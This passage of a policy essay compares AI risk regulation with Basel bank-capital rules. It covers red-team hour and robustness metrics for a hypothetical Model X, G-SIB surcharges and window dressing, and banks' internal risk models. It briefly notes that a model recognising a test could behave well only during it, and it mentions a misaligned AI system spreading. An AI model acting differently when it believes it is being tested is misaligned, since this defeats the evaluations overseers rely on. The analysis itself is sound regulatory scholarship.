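Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measure how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. Each tester's hours are multiplied by a weight for independence from the developer and a weight for access. The access weight is 1 for a tester with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for one who can only send it questions. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts, in long tasks and in unfamiliar conditions.

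Mehta's appendix applies the three metrics to an imaginary Model X, a research agent with about 400 users inside a large AI company. All the limits and tiers are illustrative. Model X took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. Its reach is higher than an isolated model's because it can write to a system that feeds the company's production software. These values give a central ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Mehta bases the requirement on the top of both ranges, so that disclosing too little leads to a stricter requirement. The resulting ECAR is 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵.

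A model in the top tier needs 1,000 weighted hours of testing, and Model X falls well short:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Its ARS is 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its safe behaviour breaks down in long tasks. The developer must therefore restrict the model's network access to an approved list, suspend its link to the production software until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

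Mehta never merges the three metrics into one score. Too little testing or a low ARS is enough to raise the requirement, so a developer cannot make up for a brittle model with a small blast radius. This is the best feature of the design. Mehta also tightens the controls immediately after a worrying result on a dangerous-capability test, and adjusts the requirements to the pace of progress across the industry.

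ECAR itself has serious problems. Uncertainty about reach puts Model X in the top tier, but Mehta attributes the placement to the company's incomplete disclosure of the tools the model can use, which widened the range for autonomy. If the company had disclosed everything and confirmed an autonomy of exactly 0.70, the upper value for reach would still give 5.25 × 10²⁵, enough for the top tier. With reach fixed at 0.15 and autonomy left uncertain, the figure would be 3.8 × 10²⁵, too low for the top tier.

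A factor near zero also brings the whole product close to zero. Mehta notes that a maximally capable model in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no outside connections, would score close to zero. He would therefore recalculate the score whenever a model's deployment changes and set a small minimum reach for any model above a capability threshold, though such a threshold is the kind of line a graded system was meant to replace. A small minimum might also leave a dangerous model below the top tier. A sandboxed model with Model X's compute and an autonomy of 1 would need a reach of about 0.17 to enter that tier, more than the 0.15 assigned to Model X with its 400 users. With a minimum of 0.05, it would score 1.5 × 10²⁵, less than a third of what the top tier requires. If someone stole the model, its reach could jump long before anyone recalculated its score.

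Mehta proposes no minimum for autonomy, so a chatbot without tools would have an autonomy and an ECAR near zero even if it could coach people in making a pathogen. This matters less for internal models, whose users are mostly staff, but Mehta calls public releases a natural second phase. ECAR does not directly measure dangerous knowledge or skill and uses only compute as a rough stand-in.

Because autonomy and reach are measured relative to the industry's leaders, a model's score can fall when a competitor advances. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as today's leader, the autonomy range of an unchanged Model X would halve and its cautious ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, below the top tier. Mehta regards this re-anchoring as an advantage for monitoring the whole industry, but it makes the score hard to defend as a measure of one model's danger.

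The testing metric measures effort, not results. Model X's developer could reach 1,000 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff (nine people working for a month), whatever they found. Mehta would discount hours spent repeating earlier tests. He also wants to count the testers' skill, but his formula has no term for it. The ARS has a different weakness. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

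Mehta concedes that critics could call his metrics "estimates layered on estimates" and warn of false assurance. He responds by treating the metrics as estimates to calibrate, and possibly refute, in pilot exercises. That seems right, but it also means the numbers are not ready to be used as a basis for legal duties.

### Where weights could come from

A better foundation would be an estimate of the harm that each capability could cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries limit risk directly. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, it is unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year.

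Koessler and colleagues suggest working backwards from such a limit. A regulator or company would choose an acceptable risk, build a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. The same risk model could supply weights, as the table shows with invented numbers for an AI model that helps with two kinds of attack.

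| | Cyberattack | Pathogen release |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1,000 | 5 |
| Success rate without the model | 2% | 0.1% |
| Success rate with the model | 3% | 0.3% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $1 trillion |
| Added expected damage per year | $50 million | $10 billion |

Expected damage gives the regulator a common unit, and in this example help with pathogens deserves 200 times the weight of help with cyberattacks. But the result is very sensitive to guesses. If an expert accepted every other number but thought the model would raise the success rate for pathogens to only 0.12%, their estimate of the added damage would be $1 billion, a tenth as much. Putting deaths and dollars on one scale is also a moral choice, which testing can't settle.

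Some of the inputs could come from past incidents and experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends identifying the worst cyber scenarios by studying past attacks such as the Morris Worm and NotPetya, surveying specialists, and holding workshops with AI researchers and security experts. But the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be hard to set and evaluate.

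Incident data can help where attacks are common, but they are of little use for catastrophes. If three years pass without a pandemic caused with AI's help, that record rules out only an annual probability above 63%, at 95% confidence. For such risks the regulator has to rely almost entirely on expert judgement, broken down into steps that people can examine and dispute.

Work from 2025 quantifies part of the link between test scores and practical ability. On Ho and colleagues' original capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which their fitted formula converts into a time horizon about 48 times as long for GPT-5. They could fit the formula because METR had already measured time horizons for many of the same models. Fitting a similar curve from time horizons to damage would require records of the damage that models of different ability had caused.

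Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and warn that risk limits may tempt companies to produce artificially low ones. They recommend using such estimates to inform capability thresholds, but not as the only basis for setting them. The same caution should apply to weights. For example, a regulator could use a risk model to decide that biology deserves much more weight than persuasion, but could not use it to justify choosing a weight of 37% over 31%.

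### How a capability differs from a loan

Mehta accepts that capability has no accounting identity to audit, and that no market continually reprices a developer's risk. An auditor can check that a loan recorded as the bank's asset matches the debt in the borrower's accounts, but no one's accounts record a model's ability to find software flaws. Capability can also be copied. A bank that sells a loan no longer has it, but when a thief copies a model, the thief and the developer both have its full capability.

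Abilities can also reinforce one another. Combining two sets of loans rarely raises the total capital a bank needs, but two abilities together can make a model more dangerous than the sum of their separate risks. If a model can write exploits but needs a person to direct each step, that person's time limits how many targets it can attack. Once it can also work unsupervised, it can attack thousands at once.

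A weighted sum could allow for this with an extra term for each pair of abilities:

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the model's rating for ability $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight for having abilities $i$ and $j$ together. Four abilities have six pairs and ten abilities have 45, and the regulator would need evidence for every weight.

A capability also depends on how people use the model. Ho and colleagues point out that benchmark scores vary with the prompt, the amount of computing the model may use on each question, and its scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and manages its work. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before each full evaluation. Two competent testers can measure different abilities in the same model, whereas a borrower owes the same amount whichever bank examiner looks at the loan. A regulator would therefore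 have to specify the tools, the amount of computing, and the amount of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. It would also have to repeat the test when better tools appeared, even if the developer had not changed the model.

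## Turning a score into obligations: the surcharge on the largest banks

A capability score has no effect until a law attaches duties to it. The Basel rules contain one composite score that already sets graded obligations, in the form of a capital surcharge on the world's largest banks. These banks must hold extra capital because the failure of one of them could damage the whole financial system. Regulators call these banks global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, and phased in the surcharge between 2016 and 2019.

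### Thirteen indicators and one score

Every bank with total exposures above €200 billion takes part in a yearly assessment based on 13 indicators. The Basel Committee treats a sample of about 75 of the largest banks as a stand-in for the world's banking system, according to Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*. For each indicator it works out a bank's share of the sample's total. The score is the weighted sum of those shares:

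$$\text{score} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i}{X_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the bank's figure for indicator $i$, $X_i$ is the sample's total and $w_i$ is the weight. A bank with 1% of everything would score 100 points. The table scores an imaginary bank that is unusually active in over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties agree directly and whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.

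| Category (20% each) | Indicator | Weight | Bank's share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 2.0% | 40 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims | 10% | 2.0% | 20 |
| | Liabilities | 10% | 2.0% | 20 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms | 6.67% | 2.4% | 16 |
| | Debts to financial firms | 6.67% | 2.4% | 16 |
| | Securities issued | 6.67% | 1.5% | 10 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients | 6.67% | 1.5% | 10 |
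| | Payments | 6.67% | 1.5% | 10 |
| | Underwriting | 3.33% | 3.0% | 10 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 3.0% | 10 |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% | 6.0% | 40 |
| | Assets without a market price | 6.67% | 3.0% | 20 |
| | Securities for trading or sale | 6.67% | 1.8% | 12 |
| Total | | 100% | | 234 |

The surcharge begins at 130 points and rises in steps, which the Committee calls buckets. The last column shows the number of banks in each bucket on the list of 25 November 2026, as reported by the Chinese financial outlet 第一财经 in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

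| Bucket | Score | Surcharge, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

If the imaginary bank has €500 billion in risk-weighted assets, its score of 234 means it must hold an extra €7.5 billion of the highest-quality capital. The penalty for falling short is also mild at first. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a US bank without enough capital to cover its surcharge faces limits on shareholder payouts and bonuses.

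This score has the same compensation problem as a weighted sum of AI abilities. A bank that handled 19% of the sample's payments and did nothing else would score 127 and escape the surcharge, although its collapse could stop a large part of the world's payments. To address this, national supervisors can use their judgment, with the Basel Committee's approval, to add a bank that scores below 130 or move one to another bucket. The conditions for moving a bank down are stricter than for moving it up.

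Another difficulty with the relative scale is that no bank's score would change if every bank doubled its derivatives. The United States therefore calculates a second score, which uses fixed coefficients based on global totals from 2012 and 2013 and replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term market borrowing. The higher of the two resulting surcharges applies. JPMorgan's surcharge under the American calculation is double its Basel surcharge, according to *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring* (Migliorato, 2025).

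Fixed coefficients have the opposite fault, because they count inflation and ordinary economic growth as added risk. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined scores of the eight US G-SIBs rose by 18% on the fixed scale and fell by 3% on the relative one. The Federal Reserve calls systemic risk "inherently a relative concept" and wants to link the coefficients to the size of the US economy. That reasoning doesn't apply to dangerous abilities, because a relative scale would lower an unchanged model's score whenever its rivals advanced, as Mehta's measure does. An AI score should therefore use a fixed scale.

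### Shrinking the score in December

Banks report most of the indicators as of the last day of the financial year. Suppose the imaginary bank cuts its derivatives by 15% in December and rebuilds them in January, a practice regulators call window dressing. Its share falls from 6% to about 5.1%, its score drops from 234 to 228, and its surcharge falls to 1%. By reducing its business for a few weeks, it lowers its capital requirement by €2.5 billion for a year. If all the other banks did this and it did not, its share would rise to 7% and its score to about 241, so each bank also has a defensive reason to do it.

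There is good evidence that scores dip at year-end. In an article for the European Central Bank (ECB), *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, Torstensson and Welz (2023) used data from the first three quarters of each year to estimate scores for 18 large European banks. For the eight G-SIBs among them, the estimates were on average 7 points above the official scores, and the largest gap for any bank was 38 points. Repos, short-term loans secured on bonds, fell by 25% in the days before year-end and took more than ten days to recover. According to a 2021 BIS paper reported by BusinessLIVE (2024), up to 13 EU banks would have faced tougher requirements without window dressing, and three of them avoided the G-SIB list.

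A dip alone doesn't prove that the surcharge caused it. Clients trade less over the holidays, and some bank taxes and other rules also use year-end figures. To separate these causes, Naylor, Corrias and Welz used confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks, which held 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. Their Basel Committee working paper relies on the fact that the surcharge rises in steps. A bank just below a step has a strong reason to keep its score down, while one in the middle of a bucket has little to gain, and holidays and taxes should affect both.

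They compared 15 banks whose scores were usually no more than 40 points below a step with 55 others. Before the surcharge took effect in 2016, both groups' derivatives were about 5% lower at year-end than in the quarters on either side. Afterwards the dip stayed about the same for the 55 but grew to more than 20% in 2019 for the 15. After adjusting for size, business model, capital and country, they found that the surcharge added 8 percentage points on average to these banks' dip. The 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so the surcharge removed roughly €30 trillion a year, about half of the whole year-end contraction. These are face values, which are used to calculate payments, and the sums banks could lose are far smaller. In a later summary, Naylor, Corrias and Welz put the effect at 3% to 5% of global activity.

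Fifteen banks are a small group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in 2020 or 2021. The result for repos was also weaker. Even so, the two groups behaved alike for years and diverged after the surcharge arrived, which is hard to explain without the surcharge. The banks made this effort over an indicator that makes up less than 7% of the score.

The large US banks dispute this accusation. Their association, the Financial Services Forum, compared its eight members, all G-SIBs, with 29 smaller US banks that report the same data but score far below the level that triggers the surcharge. Between 2018 and 2023, scores in both groups sometimes rose and sometimes fell in the last quarter, and the Forum saw no clear difference between the groups. It suggests tax planning, year-end accounting and contract renewals as other causes of the changes. But the comparison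 mixes G-SIBs that are close to a step with those that are not, which could easily hide an effect concentrated in a few banks near a step. It also has no data from before 2016. Still, the Forum's figures are evidence against the idea that every large US bank shrinks its score every December.

The IIF (2024), a global association of financial firms, considers window dressing a remote possibility because each indicator has little correlation with the total score. In the worked example, a 15% cut in derivatives moves the score by only six points, but that is enough to lower the surcharge of a bank whose score is four points above a step.

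### Averages and smaller steps

The obvious remedy is to average figures from across the year. Torstensson and Welz point out that a dip on the last day of the year would count for a quarter of the average if banks used quarter-end figures, and a twelfth if they used month-end figures. Daily averages would remove almost all of the distortion but would require more reporting.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year. It favoured daily data as the default, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*, and suggested starting in January 2027. In March 2026 the Committee's oversight body endorsed a targeted review of the G-SIB standard, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). In May the Committee reported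 only that it had taken stock of its work on window dressing. It does not appear to have issued a final standard, with a month left before the suggested start date.

The Federal Reserve's proposal of March 2026 would require daily or monthly averages for several indicators and narrow the steps on the American scale. It would also lower scores by dividing most of the fixed coefficients by 1.2. The proposal would cut required capital at the largest US banks by 3.8%, according to *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, which expected a final rule later that year. On 2 December 2026 the reforms were still a prospect. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported that six US banks then faced higher surcharges at home than under Basel, and that the gap was the widest on record.

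Narrower steps reduce the largest reward for window dressing but spread smaller rewards to more banks. At present the imaginary bank saves €2.5 billion by losing six points if that takes it across a step, and nothing if it doesn't. If the surcharge rose smoothly at the same average rate, losing six points would save €150 million wherever the bank stood. Every bank would then have a modest reason to shrink in December, so smooth scales need averaging as well.

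### AI duties that can rise by degrees

An AI regulator should use the highest score that any of a developer's models has reached, rather than an average over the year. Averaging works for banks because a bank that is smaller for most of the year poses less risk during that time, but a thief can copy a dangerous model even if the developer has it for only one month. The regulator should also require a new assessment whenever a model becomes much more capable. If assessments happened only on a fixed annual date, a developer could finish its strongest model a week after the assessment and face no extra obligations for almost a year.

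Some duties could then rise smoothly with the score. Suppose a regulator requires 100 hours of outside testing at a score of 40 and doubles the hours with every ten points. A model scoring 60 would need 400 hours and one scoring 80 would need 1,600. Lowering a score from 60 to 59 would save only 27 hours, so developers would have little reason to cheat. The regulator could likewise require more frequent reports and audits as the score rises, with audits every two years at 40, every year at 60 and every six months at 80.

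These duties are less uniform than capital. Each extra euro of capital absorbs another euro of losses, but a second 200 hours of testing may find much less than the first 200, or may find the only serious flaw.

Security rises less smoothly. A developer can spend 10% more on it, but one unprotected copy of the model can make the rest of the spending useless. It makes more sense to set a few levels, each designed to stop a certain kind of attacker, such as ordinary criminals or a foreign intelligence service. But that brings back steps, which give developers a reason to stay just below each one.

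Release and continued training are mostly yes-or-no decisions. A developer can release a model in stages, first to selected customers and then to the public, but each stage is another yes-or-no decision, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Restrictions like those Mehta imposes on Model X fall between full freedom and a ban, and they can become gradually stricter as long as the developer still controls the model.

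The regulator shouldn't use the total score to settle the yes-or-no questions, because the biology specialist could pass with a moderate total, just as the payments bank does with 127. Those questions need a separate trigger for each dangerous capability that applies whatever the total. Catching the payments bank depends on a supervisor noticing it and persuading the Basel Committee. A trigger written into the rules in advance would be quicker and harder to lobby against.

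### Money set aside against misalignment

The most literal way to copy Basel would be to make AI developers set aside capital against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The reserve would grow with the model's measured risk. Since reserves earn investors less than money spent on growth, a developer that could show its model was safer would have lower costs, which would give investors a reason to care about alignment. Unlike testing, a reserve is also easy to adjust in small steps and to audit.

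Banks can lend out their capital, but an AI rule would have to require cash or safe assets that the company could not spend. A capital ratio alone would not be enough, because a start-up funded entirely by its shareholders would meet any ratio on its first day, even if it had already spent most of the money on computing.

A bigger problem is that the reserve may be too small. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue and a 10% reserve would have $2 billion available. That might pay for the damage from a serious cyberattack, but it is only 0.2% of the $1 trillion assumed earlier for a pathogen release. When bank capital runs out, a central bank can still lend to the financial system, but Mehta points out that nothing comparable exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread.

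The people harmed would also need a legal right to the money. A bank's losses reduce its capital automatically, because the bank owns the loans that fail. Harm from an AI model falls mainly on outsiders, and the developer bears no cost until a court or statute makes it pay. A reserve linked to revenue would also miss models that a company uses only internally, since they have no sales of their own. Reserves could support a liability law for moderate harms. They would protect against catastrophe only by giving developers an incentive to build safer models, and that incentive depends on measuring misalignment well.

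### Scoring the company

The surcharge applies to a whole bank. An AI regulator could likewise attach duties to the developer, regardless of how its individual models score. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this should be the main approach. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current year.

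They argue, in part, that compute has become hard to define. A law would have to specify whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate training data. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can follow company spending more easily. A company-level rule also avoids having to define when an updated model counts as a new one.

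They also argue that if a law takes effect only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look. This is a serious objection to using a capability score to decide who is regulated, but a much weaker one if the score decides only how much a regulated company must do. The G-SIB assessment already separates these two decisions. Any bank with exposures above €200 billion has to disclose its indicators, so it cannot avoid a high score by declining to calculate one. Similarly, a spending threshold could decide which developers must have their models tested, and the results could set the level of their duties.

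Company-level rules would also cover dangers that don't show up in any single model's score. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer with two models, a highly autonomous one that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker one that has it. Each might get a moderate score, but together they could be dangerous. A company may also fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

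Mehta would add a class of Systemically Important AI Institutions, modelled on the G-SIB list. It would cover laboratories whose abilities, concentration of computing power or role in other firms' systems would make their failure a problem for the whole AI sector. Each laboratory's requirements would grow with its overall footprint. A regulator could measure how closely developers are connected by looking at shared base models, cloud providers and outside tools, much as the Basel Committee looks at banks' debts to one another. Mehta concedes that banking needed decades of regulatory reporting before it could make such measurements, and that the AI equivalents do not yet exist.

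Until they do, a company score would probably rest on spending, computing power and number of users. These indicate how far the harm from a failure could spread but, like revenue, are weak evidence of whether the company's models are dangerous. A high company score should therefore add to the duties set by a capability score, but a low one should never reduce them.

Companies can also evade a spending test, and the test can miss a company it should cover. A developer might divide its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to treat these as one company, since banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and few developers are at the frontier. They are more worried about small developers. If it becomes cheap to develop a model that can help make biological weapons, a company spending $50 million could build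 one and have no obligations under their rule. They admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Applying the separate triggers to every developer, whatever its size, would be a partial remedy, but someone would still have to test a small company's model to find out whether it had crossed one.

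## Internal models: when the regulated firm measures its own risk

The company that built an AI model is usually best placed to test it, because it has full access to the model, plenty of computing power and staff who know how it works. Banks have a similar advantage over regulators in judging borrowers. Basel II tried to use that advantage by letting banks estimate their own risks, and German loan records show how the estimates changed once capital requirements depended on them.

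### How a bank's model wins approval

A bank knows that one furniture maker it lends to has paid its debts early for twenty years and that another has just lost its main customer. A regulator who sets fixed weights cannot know this. Regulators hoped that using banks' knowledge would match capital more closely to risk and encourage banks to measure risk better.

They also offered a small discount to cover the cost of building models. Behn and colleagues calculated the discount using data on German company loans from 2008 to 2012. Among banks that were moving to internal models, the loans still under fixed weights had an average risk weight of 61.6%. Basel II's formula would have given the same loans 59.0%.

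A German bank that wanted to use its own models first gave the supervisor a plan that divided its loans into portfolios and set a timetable of up to five years for moving them to the models. For each portfolio, the bank had to show that it had used the model in its business for at least three years and that the model measured credit risk well. The supervisor then examined the model. After approval, every existing and new loan in the portfolio moved to the model permanently, so the bank could not move only the loans that would benefit it most. The bank also had to check the model every year and correct it if defaults did not match the estimates.

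Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the data applied to use internal models, but they made about half of the loans. Many such banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors examined the models one at a time.

### One company, two estimates

Supervisors could not examine everything at once, so a bank often had approved models for some of its loans but not yet for others. It estimated a probability of default (PD) for loans in both groups, since it needed a record of estimates to win approval. But a PD affected the bank's capital requirement only if the loan was already under an approved model.

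Behn and colleagues used this delay to compare banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from Bank A, whose model has been approved, and from Bank B, whose model is awaiting approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default within a year. Their estimates should be similar, because German loan contracts generally treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. But estimates from approved models, which counted for capital, were 22% to 29% lower than estimates from models awaiting approval.

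Even if banks moved their safest portfolios first, that can't explain different estimates for the same company. The approved models were also slightly better at identifying which borrowers would default, so if anything their estimates should have been more accurate.

The estimates were also too low compared with actual defaults. The table sorts the loans under approved models into four equal groups by reported PD.

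| Reported PD | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported PD | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using reported PDs | Capital using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than the rules required. The safest group accounted for €24.4 billion of the shortfall. This rough calculation covers only the unsecured part of loans to companies that owed a bank at least €1.5 million.

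The 76% is much larger than we would expect from the gap between two banks' estimates for the same company. Correcting that gap raises the capital requirement for a typical borrower by at most 17.5%. The 76%, however, is measured against actual defaults and includes the safest loans, where the errors were largest and the formula is steepest.

Between 2008 and 2012, the approved models' estimates were too low both in the severe recession, when a jump in defaults will make estimates based on past data too low, and in every year of the recovery. For loans still waiting to move to an approved model, the average estimate was close to the default rate in 2008 and slightly above it afterwards.

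The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky. For the same company in the same year, they charged higher interest on loans under approved models than on other loans. The interest rate data cover only a small part of the sample, but they are evidence against the view that the errors were innocent. Supervisors could not have made this comparison because they did not see the rates on individual loans. Banks with less capital also reported lower probabilities of default for the same company than banks with more capital did.

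Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks openly lowered their risk estimates for existing borrowers. When an old loan moved to an approved model and the bank reassessed the company, the company's estimated probability of default (PD) did not change significantly. The problem was mostly in new lending. By 2010, loans made in the year after the reform had defaulted more often than predicted, and the gap between actual and predicted default rates was about one percentage point wider than for loans made in the year before the reform. Loans under fixed risk weights showed no such difference.

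This could happen without anyone entering a false number. A loan officer who has doubts about a company's management may leave them out of the model. Competition can have the same effect. If five banks assess a company and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank will keep winning the borrowers whose risk it has most underestimated. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, though they think the interest rates suggest that banks were aware of the higher risk. In either case, the bank has too little capital, and there is no altered rating for an examiner to find.

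### Similar findings elsewhere

*The manipulation of basel risk-weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) studied 115 banks in 21 mostly rich countries. Once a bank had approval for its models, its risk-weighted assets fell as a share of its total assets, and changes in what it owned did not fully explain the fall. The fall was largest at weakly capitalised banks. In their summary of an earlier version, Mariathasan and Merrouche report that approval also made the ratio much less useful for telling the banks that later failed from the rest.

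Their study compares whole banks, so it can't hold the borrower constant as the German one does. Plosser and Santos could, because they used American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one company. They found that banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same loan, and that these banks' estimates tracked the loan's interest rate less closely.

A new model can quickly change a bank's measured risk, as happened at JPMorgan in 2012. Banks measure trading risk with value-at-risk, a loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days. In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was pushing the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit. The bank then switched the office to a new model, which cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million, according to a later US Senate investigation. The office later lost at least $6.2 billion. JPMorgan's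 own inquiry found that staff ran the model partly by copying and pasting between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank returned to the old model in May.

### Right order, wrong level

Banks hold different assets, so a low average risk weight may simply mean that a bank lends to safe borrowers. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared about 100 large banks and attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights to differences in their assets. It also asked 32 banks to rate the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky each one was. At the extremes, this disagreement could raise or lower a 10% capital ratio by two percentage points, though the effect at most banks was smaller.

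*The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights* (Bruno, Corielli and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent defence of internal models. It compares European banks' average risk weights with the volatility of their assets, inferred from share prices. Across all banks the two measures were unrelated. But among banks with internal models, those with higher risk weights had more volatile assets, and the link was stronger where banks used their models more widely. It held even for weakly capitalised banks and during the financial crisis.

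This is compatible with the German evidence, because if every bank reports half its true risk, the riskiest bank still reports the most. Bruno and colleagues conclude that internal models may lower average risk weights while making them more informative. But a capital requirement depends on the size of the risk estimate, so a bank that ranks its borrowers perfectly by risk can still have far too little capital.

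The European Central Bank tried to correct the models without abolishing them. In a targeted review that ended in 2021, it carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. Its corrections added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets calculated with the reviewed models. At a capital requirement of 8%, that is €22 billion of extra capital. The banks kept their models, often with limits on their use. So close supervision can correct many shortcomings, but this review took several years and came more than a decade after Basel II.

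### Checking forecasts against losses

Trading models are easier to check than loan models, because a trading desk has a new result every day. When the Basel Committee first let banks use their own models for trading risk, in 1996, it also introduced a backtest, which compares past forecasts with what actually happened:

1. Each day, the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100.
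2. The next day, it compares the forecast with its actual result. A loss larger than the forecast counts as an exception.
3. After 250 trading days, or about a year, it counts the exceptions. An accurate model should average 2.5.
4. The count determines a multiplier. The capital requirement is normally the bank's average value-at-risk over the previous 60 days times this multiplier.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
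|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 |

The Committee allowed for bad luck. If exceptions occur independently, an accurate model still has an 11% chance of producing five or more in a year. This tolerance also means that weak models often pass. A model whose forecasts fail on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, has a 44% chance of producing four or fewer exceptions.

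The rising multiplier also makes it less profitable to understate risk. Suppose the accurate forecast for a desk is $10 million and its daily results follow a bell curve. The last column of the table omits the conversion from one-day to ten-day losses, which affects every row equally.

| Forecast the bank reports | Exceptions to expect in a year | Multiplier | Forecast × multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
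| $10 million | 2.5 | 3.00 | $30 million |
| $8 million | 8 | 3.75 | $30 million |
| $5 million | 31 | 4.00 | $20 million |

If a bank cuts its forecasts by 20%, the higher multiplier cancels the saving, but the multiplier stops at 4, so a bank that halves its forecasts still needs less capital. The Committee therefore told supervisors to presume that a model with ten or more exceptions is faulty, and supervisors can withdraw permission to use it.

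The backtest did not end underreporting. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, whom Behn and colleagues cite in support, found that banks had more exceptions in the quarter after their equity fell. Still, outsiders could count the losses that exceeded the forecast. A trading desk produces 250 results a year but a loan portfolio produces only one default rate, so a misleading loan model can stay in use much longer.

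### The American proposal to end internal models

In March 2026, US regulators proposed to stop letting banks use their own models for credit risk and operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets now calculate their capital requirements twice, once with their own models and once with standardised weights. The proposal would replace both with a single calculation based on standardised methods, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). For trading, it would replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days.

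In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in general terms that the change would streamline the rules, remove duplication and align requirements better with risk. She called the end of internal credit models the proposal's largest departure from the Basel standard and acknowledged that it would mean higher charges than foreign competitors face. In their abandoned 2023 proposal, regulators had objected more directly that the models were complex and produced unwarranted differences between banks.

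The 2026 proposals would abolish the models, but together with earlier changes to stress tests, they would also lower the largest banks' requirements for the highest-quality capital by 4.8%, according to the Federal Reserve estimate that Orrick reports. A regulator can adopt a measure that is harder to manipulate and still require less capital.

The rule was not yet final at the start of December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finish it shortly, but she gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

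If Bruno and colleagues are right, the United States will lose some information about which banks are risky. That loss may be worth accepting where a regulator can fall back on usable fixed weights. AI regulators have nothing comparable yet, so they can't simply stop relying on developers' own measurements.

### AI developers as their own examiners

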